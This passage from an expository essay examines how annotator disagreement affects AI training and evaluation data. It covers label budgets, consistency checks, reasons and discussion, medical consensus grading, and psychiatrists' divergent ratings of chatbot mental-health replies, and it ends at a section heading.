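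Single labels also give a misleading measure of a classifier's accuracy. If the labels are right 80% of the time, a classifier that is 80% accurate will appear to be 68% accurate, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend using single labels to rank models, after first collecting several answers per item on a small sample to find out whether the question is ambiguous.

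### Training on noisy labels

Labelling mistakes do different damage in training, because the model learns from them. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 12 datasets after deliberately flipping some of the labels. In one experiment, on mushroom data, the only cost of a new example was its label. When 60% of labels were correct and training started with 100 mushrooms, collecting more labels for the same mushrooms produced a better model than labelling new ones, but when 80% were correct and training started with 50, labelling new mushrooms worked better.

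Repeated labelling looks even better when examples cost money. In another experiment, an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, so an example with five labels cost twice as much as one with a single label. When 60% of the labels were correct, five labels per example gave better models for the same money on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Keeping both answers as weighted training examples, an early form of soft label, worked at least as well as the majority vote, but had no advantage when 80% of the labels were correct.

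These experiments assume that all annotators are equally accurate on every item and make independent mistakes. They also used simulated annotators, and someone who is right 60% of the time on a two-way choice is only slightly more accurate than guessing. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found the same pattern with images of handwritten digits, where repeated labels became more valuable as noise increased. But Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman in which fine-tuning modern language models on labels with realistic errors worked better with more examples labeled once each than with fewer examples labeled repeatedly.

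### Estimating how opinion divides

If 60% of readers find a joke harmless and 40% find it offensive, three randomly chosen readers will all agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%, and the joke will look uncontroversial. At least two of the three will find it offensive, which is the minority view, with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35%. Neither result requires any reader to make a mistake, because the variation comes entirely from which three people the developer happened to ask.

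The standard error of a measured share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true share and n is the number of answers. About 95% of measured shares fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. To get within 10 percentage points of a 60% share, a developer needs n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1², or about 92 answers. To get within 5 points takes about 369.

| Answers | All agree | Majority on the smaller side | Measured share within 10 points of 60% |
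|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| 5 | 9% | 32% | 35% |
| 13 | 0.1% | 23% | 60% |
| 93 | Practically never | 2% | About 95% |

(Five answers do worse than three in the last column because the only share within range is exactly 3 out of 5, whereas 2 out of 3 also happens to be close enough.)

The formula assumes a random sample of the population in question. Ninety-two crowd workers under 40 would give a fairly precise estimate of what that group thinks, but not necessarily of what a wider population thinks.

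Few datasets come close to 92 answers per item, although researchers have collected 100 for some language-inference items. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) uses one set of 10,000 posts labelled for offensiveness, with an average of 2.5 answers per post. That is far too few to describe opinion on any single post, but a model can pool answers across similar posts. If it is trained on 100 jokes about old people with three answers each, it can use all 300 answers to learn how such jokes usually divide readers. It can then predict a 60% to 40% split for a joke on which all three annotators happened to agree.

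Pooling works only to the extent that disagreement can be predicted from the text. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models' predictions of how much ratings would vary correlated with the actual variation at about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. Some models trained to predict the whole label distribution did better than models trained to predict the variation directly. Even a perfect model would not have reached a correlation of 1, because the human ratings were only samples.

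### Items and raters in recent AI evaluations

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a budget between items and raters when people disagree. They fitted a simulation to five sets of human labels, including ratings of toxic comments and chatbot safety. One simulated model answered each item with the same probabilities as the human population, and a second did the same with some random noise added. They varied the total number of answers from 100 to 50,000, and the number per item from 1 to 500, to see when a statistical test could detect that the first model was better.

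For every dataset, at least one way of scoring needed no more than 1,000 answers in total, almost always with more than 10 per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more items when scoring a model against the majority answer, and more raters per item when scoring it against the range of opinion.

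That simulation treated every answer as if it came from a new person. In practice, one strict annotator may rate hundreds of items, and her strictness doesn't average out as she rates more of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore resampled real ratings with and without keeping track of who gave them. They created the worse model by randomly changing 30% of its answers. These are the smallest budgets that detected the difference, with the best number of answers per item:

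| Dataset | Are raters tracked across items? | Accuracy against the majority answer | Average error in the label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | No | 5,000 answers, 40 per item | 1,000 answers, 40 per item |
| Chatbot safety | Yes | 5,000 answers, 40 per item | 1,000 answers, 100 per item |
| Toxic comments | No | 500 answers, 1 per item | 500 answers, 9 per item |
| Toxic comments | Yes, within batches | 2,500 answers, 1 per item | 1,000 answers, 20 per item |

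When only 20% of answers were changed and raters were tracked, comparing the models' accuracy against the majority answer did not identify the worse model on chatbot safety with any number of answers up to 50,000. But 2,500 answers were enough to identify it by comparing the models' average error in the label distribution.

The results for toxic comments fit Dorner and Hardt's advice to collect one label per item for majority scoring, but the results for chatbot conversations do not. This is probably because each simulated model gives as many answers per item as the human raters do, rather than one fixed answer, so adding raters also makes the model's overall verdict steadier. Some of the apparent benefit of extra raters may come from the model's extra answers.

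Tests with the smallest budgets can also miss errors that occur only in certain kinds of conversation. A test with 1,000 answers and 100 per item covers just ten conversations. That was enough to detect errors that the researchers had scattered at random, but a real chatbot might fail only when a user mentions medication, and ten conversations could easily include no mention of it.

### Extra answers where the first ones split

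A developer can save money by asking two annotators about each item and adding a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same label as a majority vote of three, since a third answer can't overturn two that match. If annotators are right 80% of the time, they disagree on 32% of items, so each item needs 2.32 answers on average instead of 3.

Dorner and Hardt mention that this design could make repeated labelling more competitive. In the earlier example, 3,000 answers would cover about 1,290 comments and identify the better classifier about 83% of the time. That is better than the 80% from three answers per comment but worse than the 87% from single labels.

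A more flexible design is to collect answers for each item until its label is sufficiently certain. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested such a rule with simulated annotators and a budget of 15,000 answers. The rule let the budget cover about 23% to 50% more examples, depending on the conditions.

How well the rule works depends on how it measures certainty. Sheng and colleagues found that sending more annotators to the items with the most evenly divided answers eventually did worse than spreading answers evenly across all items. If annotators are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes to 400 looks badly divided, so the project keeps paying for more answers even though the correct label is hardly in doubt. Meanwhile, items on which the first three annotators agreed get no more answers, although 23% of those unanimous labels are wrong at that level of accuracy.

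Sheng and colleagues got better results with a score that also accounts for the number of answers, so that a 2 to 1 split counts as less certain than 600 to 400. The best method combined this score with the trained model's uncertainty about the item. When 60% of the labels were correct, model accuracy with this method averaged 79.5% across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% for spreading the answers evenly.

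For questions of opinion, stopping once the first annotators agree can hide disagreement. On a joke that divides readers 60% to 40%, the first two annotators agree 52% of the time, and a developer who stops there records no disagreement. Developers can still collect extra answers for the most divided items, because a 90% to 10% split needs only about 35 answers for a 10-point margin of error, compared with 92 for a 60% to 40% split. But the first round has to be large enough to tell these items apart, since with three answers even the 90% to 10% item shows a split 27% of the time.

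### Asking for probabilities and forecasts

Another way to learn more from each annotator is to ask for a probability instead of a label. Suppose three pharmacists put the chance that a dose is safe at 55%, 60% and 5%. Counted as votes, these are two for "safe" and one for "unsafe", even though the first two pharmacists are nearly guessing. If safe and unsafe doses are equally common and the pharmacists judge independently, their odds multiply to (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.096, or a 9% chance that the dose is safe.

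This calculation assumes that the stated probabilities are well calibrated, although most of the experts in Cooke's collection of studies were poorly calibrated. A developer can check calibration on gold questions and score the answers with a squared penalty, which gives annotators the lowest expected loss when they state the probability they believe. An annotator who says 70% would lose 0.3² = 0.09 points if the dose is safe and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't. If she really believes 70%, her expected loss is 0.21, compared with 0.30 if she says 100%.

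For questions of opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive, the developer can ask annotators to forecast what share of readers would say yes. If forecasts are typically off by 15 percentage points in unrelated directions, the average of ten forecasts has a standard error of about 4.7 points, as precise as a survey of roughly 107 readers. But annotators who mix with similar people may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't correct that. The developer could survey 100 readers about each of 20 jokes, compare the results with the forecasts, and correct for any consistent error in the forecasts for the remaining jokes.

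Forecasts can also help when most annotators are wrong about a fact. Suppose 60% of pharmacists call a dose safe, while 40% know that the guidance has recently changed and call it unsafe. The first group expects 90% of colleagues to say "safe". The second group expects 80% to say so, because it knows that many colleagues haven't heard about the change. The average forecast is that 14% will say "unsafe", but 40% do. The "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is "unsafe", the correct answer. The rule works when those who know the truth also realise that others don't.

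If readers predicted that 14% would find a joke offensive and 40% did, the same rule would label the joke offensive. But the developer would have learned only that readers underestimate how many people it offends.

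## Telling mistakes from differences that should be kept

A table of labels doesn't show why annotators disagree, so a developer needs other evidence before deciding whether to correct their answers or keep them.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 120 works and grouped the causes of disagreement under the item, the task and the annotator. In practice it helps to separate five causes, because they need different tests and remedies:

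| Cause | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or unqualified annotators | Mix in items with clear-cut answers, and repeat some items later | Correct or discard the answers |
| Vague instructions | Ask annotators what they took the question to mean | Clarify the question and ask again |
| Missing context | Show the context to half of the annotators and compare the answers | Add the context and ask again |
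| An ambiguous item | Ask for reasons, and see whether annotators accept one another's readings | Keep the spread, or rewrite the item if the ambiguity is an accident |
| Different values or methods | Check that the answers are stable and that the reasons hold up | Keep the spread, unless the project needs everyone to use one standard |

Even plain questions can be vague. Fleisig and colleagues mention annotators who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They also describe Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" arose because some English words and their Spanish translations cover slightly different objects, so telling the labellers to concentrate would not have helped. They cite a survey of crowd workers in which over half wanted more context and over two-thirds thought that knowing the task's purpose would help.

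### Asking the same person again

Suppose 60% of the answers about a joke are "harmless" and 40% are "offensive". The annotators may form two groups with settled views, or each annotator may be undecided and say "harmless" six times out of ten. In both cases, two annotators contradict each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But if the developer asks the same people again a week later, those with settled views repeat their answers, while the undecided contradict themselves 48% of the time.

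A useful check is therefore to compare how often annotators contradict themselves with how often they disagree with one another. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two annotators with the same tendencies would also disagree on about 25% of items, so only disagreement beyond that would suggest that they see things differently.

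*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether people's answers reflect genuine preferences before combining them. It draws on political science, where Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random over a few months. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude, and to answer out of politeness. Others do have relevant views but put together an answer on the spot that depends on what they happen to notice.

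Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 cases, an annotator's scores for an identical reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

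These labels are interpretations. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content. A rating may also depend on what else was on the screen, such as a better reply to the same greeting. The 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Among pairs of near-identical items in PRISM, 20% had a gap of at least 15 points in the main analysis, compared with 55% in a check that included far more pairs.

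A related test is to reword an item and check whether the same person rates both versions similarly. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs among these requests that they considered equivalent. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 5% of cases for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24% for the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

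A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the annotators may have disagreed with those decisions. They rated one reactor request 80 on average and the other 65. The first was about how to ignore alarms, which some people may have found more reckless than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", the wording in the second.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer might remove annotators who rate inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to the harm ratings in PluriHarms. No annotator had rated the same request twice, so the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by how much that person's ratings varied across randomly chosen requests. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across the random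 requests.

The spread of one person's ratings within a theme is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Someone who gives 5 to a question about helping a friend who self-harms and 95 to a request for self-harm methods has a good reason for the wide spread. Under the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, the same spread would count as discrimination between cases, which is a sign of expertise.

The half of the annotators with lower ratios, meaning the more consistent half, rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent annotators tend to be more lenient. The rating scale could produce some of this pattern. A strict annotator who rates nearly every self-harm request between 90 and 100 has little room to vary within that theme, while her low ratings for harmless requests elsewhere keep her random baseline high. Her strictness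 would then lower her ratio and make her look more consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure matches the sum of the two counts (28 of 150).

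Even 11.3% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary requests, because Li and colleagues chose borderline cases. They aimed to take 84% of the requests from the middle of the range between benign and harmful, where a small shift in the average is enough to change a majority.

A filter for consistency can remove people for their views, just as a gold question on a matter of opinion can. Here it would make the remaining annotators stricter than the group the developer sampled. Some of the lenient annotators may have been careless, but others may have had different values. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, though most of the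 variation came from the requests.

A developer who wants to filter should therefore repeat the actual items and compare the results before and after the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 answers raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better models.

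Repeated items won't reveal that an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because her answers will be perfectly consistent.

### Adding more people

Collecting more answers shows whether a split depended only on who happened to answer. Researchers have studied this closely in natural language inference, where annotators decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 crowd workers about each of nearly 500 items and found that the disagreements were reproducible rather than random noise, even though the task looks like a matter of logic and we might expect one right answer per item.

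Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, went further with ChaosNLI, which has 100 new answers for each of 4,645 items. For two of its three sources, they chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Two of these items turned out very differently:

| Text | Statement | Original five answers | 100 new answers |
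|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 "follows", 2 "neither" | 7 "follows", 93 "neither" |
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise | The person is falling to safety | 3 "follows", 2 "neither" | 50 "follows", 50 "neither" |

More answers revealed a strong majority for a different label on the headphones item and confirmed the split on the parachute item. The majority label changed on 25% of the selected items from one source and 32% from the other. These figures are high because Nie and colleagues selected items that had divided the original annotators. Across the full collections, the changes affect about 4% and 5% of items. In a small pilot with items on which all five original annotators had agreed, the new answers were much less divided.

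Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement to check their annotators' work. They tested people on items that more than 95% of an earlier group of 50 had answered the same way. New annotators had to get five such items right, and about 40% of those who tried the language-inference test failed. The researchers then hid more of these items in the real work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the large disagreements.

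However, people who felt uncertain were told to choose the best category anyway, and each person answered each item only once. The 50–50 split over the parachute could come from two groups who read the sentence differently, or from 100 people who were all unsure. Asking more people can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again or asking for their reasons could.

### Asking for reasons

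Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, designed a way to separate mistakes from reasonable differences. Four annotators judged 500 of the divided items from ChaosNLI. They could give more than one label or say that they didn't know, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all 1,933 label-reason pairs, including their own, with the annotators' names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense.

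Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if, on review, none of the annotators who gave it still stood by their reasons. For example, one text reported that printed advertising inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement to be judged was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator said the statement followed from the text, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the reason given.

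By this standard, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. But much of the disagreement remained:

| Labels included | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose authors still stood by them | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that most of the other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Some of the rise in alpha is automatic, because removing labels that annotators reject leaves labels that more of them share. The number of labels per item is more informative, because it would have fallen to about 1 if every disagreement had been a mistake. The annotators were three master's students and one of the researchers, so a larger and more varied group might have kept more readings.

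An annotator's second opinion isn't always better than the first. In the $5 example, another annotator wrote that the statement contradicts the text, because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later withdrew the label. It therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators found the reason convincing. Peers can also catch mistakes that annotators miss in their own reasons. Annotators or their peers rejected 153 reasons for the label "neither", and in 92 of these cases only the peers objected.

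In a later analysis of the same data, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that researchers can also use the two rounds to measure separately how consistent annotators are with themselves and with one another.

For matters of opinion, this method needs a change. If a developer wants to know how many readers find a joke offensive, showing annotators other people's arguments could alter the opinions the developer is trying to measure. It would be safer to show annotators only their own reasons and ask whether they misread anything.

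### Letting annotators confer

Discussion can correct mistakes that voting preserves. In *Cicero* (2019), crowd workers argued in real time over difficult questions about the relations that sentences express. Their average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in earlier systems that showed workers general justifications. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues had crowd workers discuss an objective task and a subjective one. Discussion could again improve accuracy, but whether a group resolved a case depended on how much its members disagreed at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it.

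The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded eye photographs for the disease on a five-point scale. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a form of adjudication. Krause and colleagues judged the earlier grades against that consensus. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs.

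| Grades | Share of moderate or worse cases found |
|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority vote of the three specialists | 88.1% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% |
| Majority vote of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

In the consensus grades, 210 of the 1,813 gradable photographs were moderate or worse. The specialists' majority vote had missed 25 of these, including 22 graded as showing no disease. Voting was better than relying on one specialist, but it couldn't recover a lesion that only one of the three had seen.

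A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority decision differed from the consensus. The most common cause, in 36% of cases, was missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease. These are mistakes and should be corrected.

Other disagreements came from the definitions. The specialists found that the official scale did not clearly separate some moderate cases from severe ones, and many of their differences disappeared once they agreed on more precise boundaries. They had also used different rules for swelling at the centre of the retina, a related condition. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as grounds for referral, while the protocol for these photographs set the limit at one disc diameter. (A disc diameter is the width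 of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) A doctor who applied the wider rule needed to know which rule the project used, and a developer would be wrong to conclude that she had overlooked something.

Discussion is slow, so Krause and colleagues used consensus grades for only 3,737 of the roughly 1.67 million photographs involved in developing their grading model. They used these grades to choose the model's settings and trained it on grades made without discussion.

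A discussion is more useful if it also produces a rule for later cases, as Chen and Zhang (2023) propose in *Judgment Sieve*. Their annotation tool scores each item separately for ambiguity and disagreement. Ambiguous items go back for more context. Items with the most disagreement go to a group, which discusses its criteria and writes a guideline for resolving similar disputes. This suits a project that needs one standard, such as a newspaper's house rules. If the newspaper wants to know what its readers think, annotators given a guideline would only learn to hide their differences.

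### Bad data and deference

A company that hired careless annotators and gave them vague instructions could excuse the bad data as a record of human diversity. Fleisig and colleagues think methods that preserve disagreement will be little used unless researchers can also maintain data quality, and they recommend clear-cut control items like those in ChaosNLI. Weber-Genzel and colleagues likewise see no conflict between removing errors and keeping reasonable differences.

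This is a good reply if developers run the checks before deciding to keep the spread of labels. More than a third of the items in VariErr contained a label that nobody defended a month later, so a developer who trained a model on all the original labels would have taught it those errors too. But the annotators still accepted more than one answer to many of the items, which is a reason not to go back to a single label for every item.

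Discussion also has a weakness: people may give in without being persuaded. A junior doctor may agree with a senior one to avoid an argument, even though status is a poor guide to accuracy, as Burgman's workshops showed. The consensus will look the same whether or not the junior doctor was persuaded. Schaekermann cites Solomon's argument that dissent is useful because it often rests on particular data or insights, which a group loses if the dissenter gives up too soon.

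The eye study can't rule out that some specialists deferred to a colleague without being convinced. When discussion changed the majority grade, it made the grade more severe on 97 photographs and less severe on 16. We would expect this pattern if one specialist had seen a tiny lesion and pointed it out to the others, but also if two had given way to the most worried of the three. The known causes of error favour the first explanation, since microaneurysms are easy to miss and easy to see once someone points to them. However, the same three people produced both the original grades and the final standard, and no second panel checked their consensus. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different panels.

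Discussion can also protect a dissenter who is right. A majority vote always overrules one annotator against four, but *Cicero* notes that in a discussion a single worker can in principle persuade the others of the right answer. Developers can make this more likely by recording everyone's private answers before and after the discussion, and by hiding names and job titles. They can also have each annotator judge similar new cases alone. Annotators who were persuaded by a reason should be able to apply it to those cases, while those who merely gave in will probably return to their old answers.

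### An order for the checks

The order of these checks matters because some depend on others. There is little point in asking 100 people a vague question, or in holding a discussion about an answer that someone clicked by accident. A sensible sequence is:

1. Decide whether the answers should reveal a fact, a population's opinions or the designers' own policy, following Coyne's distinction.
2. Mix in clear-cut control items, and remove the work of annotators who fail them.
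3. Repeat some items after a delay, and compare how often annotators contradict themselves with how often they contradict one another.
4. Ask for a short reason and for what the annotator took the question to mean. Clarify the question or add context where necessary, and collect new answers.
5. Let annotators withdraw answers that they no longer defend. If the question has a correct answer, show them one another's reasons without names.
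6. If the question has a correct answer, have qualified people discuss the remaining splits, and check the result against an independent source if there is one. If it is a matter of opinion, ask more people from the right population.
7. Keep the differences that remain, along with the reasons for them.

Four annotators answer 300 milligrams to the dosage question, and one answers 30. She is usually right, so she passed the control items. When the developer asks to see her working, she notices that she misplaced a decimal point and withdraws her answer. The developer keeps 300 as the only label. If she had answered 200 because she would prescribe a lower dose herself, she would have been answering a different question, and the developer would need to clarify that the task is to work out the dose the doctor ordered.

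The voting comment received ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. Suppose all five annotators pass the control items and give the same ratings a week later. Their reasons show that the one who chose 4 was judging whether the newspaper should delete the comment, while the one who chose 5 felt that it insulted her parents. One who chose 1 assumed it was a sarcastic reply to another reader. The developer changes the question to "How offensive do you personally find this comment?", shows the comments above it and asks again. If the annotators still disagree, the developer collects ratings from about 100 of the newspaper's readers, because five people are too few to measure the split, and keeps the label distribution. If the newspaper only wants to know whether the comment breaks its house rules, its moderators should discuss the case and settle on one answer.

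Suppose three annotators prefer the warm Reply A to the woman who lost her job, and two prefer the brisk Reply B. One of the three had overlooked the woman's words about being a burden, and changes her mind. The others give reasons that don't directly contradict each other. Those who prefer B think the woman may be at risk and that A doesn't ask about her safety, while those who prefer A think B would make her feel dismissed. All five would judge better if they could see the earlier messages, in which the woman might have said that she is seeing a doctor tomorrow.

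Once that context is added, the developer can divide the question between clinicians and people who have been in her position. The clinicians privately record whether they think the crisis line can be left out, then discuss their views and settle on one answer. The developer keeps the full range of answers from the other group. If the clinicians decide that the crisis line is necessary, a preference for A is still useful because it shows that B should be warmer.

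## When qualified doctors disagree

Clinicians can settle whether the woman who lost her job needs a crisis line number only if they can agree. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do. In one, three psychiatrists applied such different standards to chatbot replies that their scores barely matched. In the other, which covered 186 doctors, the choice of doctor made little difference to the grades on average.

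Small panels like the first are normal. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded AI answers about health. Most panels had five or fewer members, usually clinicians from a single specialty, and five-point scales were common.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users whose problems ranged from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They collected 360 replies from four language models, and three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Each level of each scale had a written description. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

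| Factor | ICC for a single psychiatrist | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
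| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

An intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.40 counts as poor, and all eight are below 0.30. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the figures to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for each reply lay from their mean. Scores of 3, 4 and 5, for example, lie an average of 0.67 points from their mean. The typical distance was 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for replies about self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues say that these two topics divided the psychiatrists most, although disagreement was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations. With only 36 replies per topic, the size of the gap between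 suicide and ADHD is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26 points). The pattern is still worrying, because mistakes about suicide are the most likely to kill someone.

### Three outlooks or three people?

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot has no access to.

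These outlooks seem to explain the scores for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which a better rubric could not reconcile. They also doubt that discussion would help, because one expert would have to abandon a defensible position and long discussions can produce conformity instead of better judgement. The interviews make this conclusion plausible for boundaries, but it has several weaknesses as a general claim.

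Because the study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, it can't separate the effect of outlook from other differences between the psychiatrists. A is a child psychiatrist with four years of experience, and B treats adults and has thirteen. Their scores might differ because of their philosophies, their patients, their seniority or their habits with five-point scales. A study would need several psychiatrists of each outlook to show that those who share one also score alike. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this, describe their result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and say other panels should try to replicate it.

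The interviews are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people don't always know how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals and later wrote down their criteria. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each specialist, using either a description of the specialist's background or that description plus the stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the model's scores less accurate for seven of the nine specialists and more accurate for only one. The model's size may partly explain this, as may the method of adjusting it, since researchers mostly use such methods to change facts in a model. But the specialists may also have described standards that they didn't apply when scoring.

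Lin and colleagues had specialists score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. Still, a one-point shift is larger than most gaps between the psychiatrists' averages.

### What a constant difference does to the statistics

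Jafari and colleagues used the absolute-agreement form of the ICC, which counts a constant difference in strictness as error. This greatly lowers the ICC on boundaries, where C's average was 1.7 points below A's. We estimate that subtracting each psychiatrist's average would raise it from 0.09 to roughly 0.2, based on the published averages and score counts and a guess about how widely B's scores varied. Differences in strictness therefore explain much of the exceptionally low figure, but even without them the psychiatrists would agree poorly about which replies were better.

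Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance, with some raters scoring high when others scored low. That is true of the psychiatrists' averages, but not of how they responded to individual replies. If A and B gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha with squared distances would be −0.5, even though nobody had ranked any reply above another. The ICC for boundaries is small but positive, which can only happen if the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together on average. Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so we would expect about 157 such cases even if their scores were unrelated.

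The harm scores have a different problem, because Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about which end of the scale is worse. When they discuss the results, they take a higher score to mean more harm, and conclude that C found the replies both the most harmful and the least helpful. But in their methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, and their appendix defines a 1 for severity as likely death or irreversible harm and a 5 as no foreseeable harm. The psychiatrists saw the appendix's definitions on the screen while rating, so those are probably right.

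C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 then mean that C thought the replies were safer than the others did, while B was the most worried about harm. So C was strict about disclaimers and warmth but lenient about danger. A developer correcting for strictness would need a separate adjustment for each factor, because a single adjustment for C would push the harm scores in the wrong direction.

The high harm scores also help explain the low ICCs for harm. All three psychiatrists found most replies fairly safe, which left little real variation for the ICC to detect.

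### Sixty thousand judgements by 186 doctors

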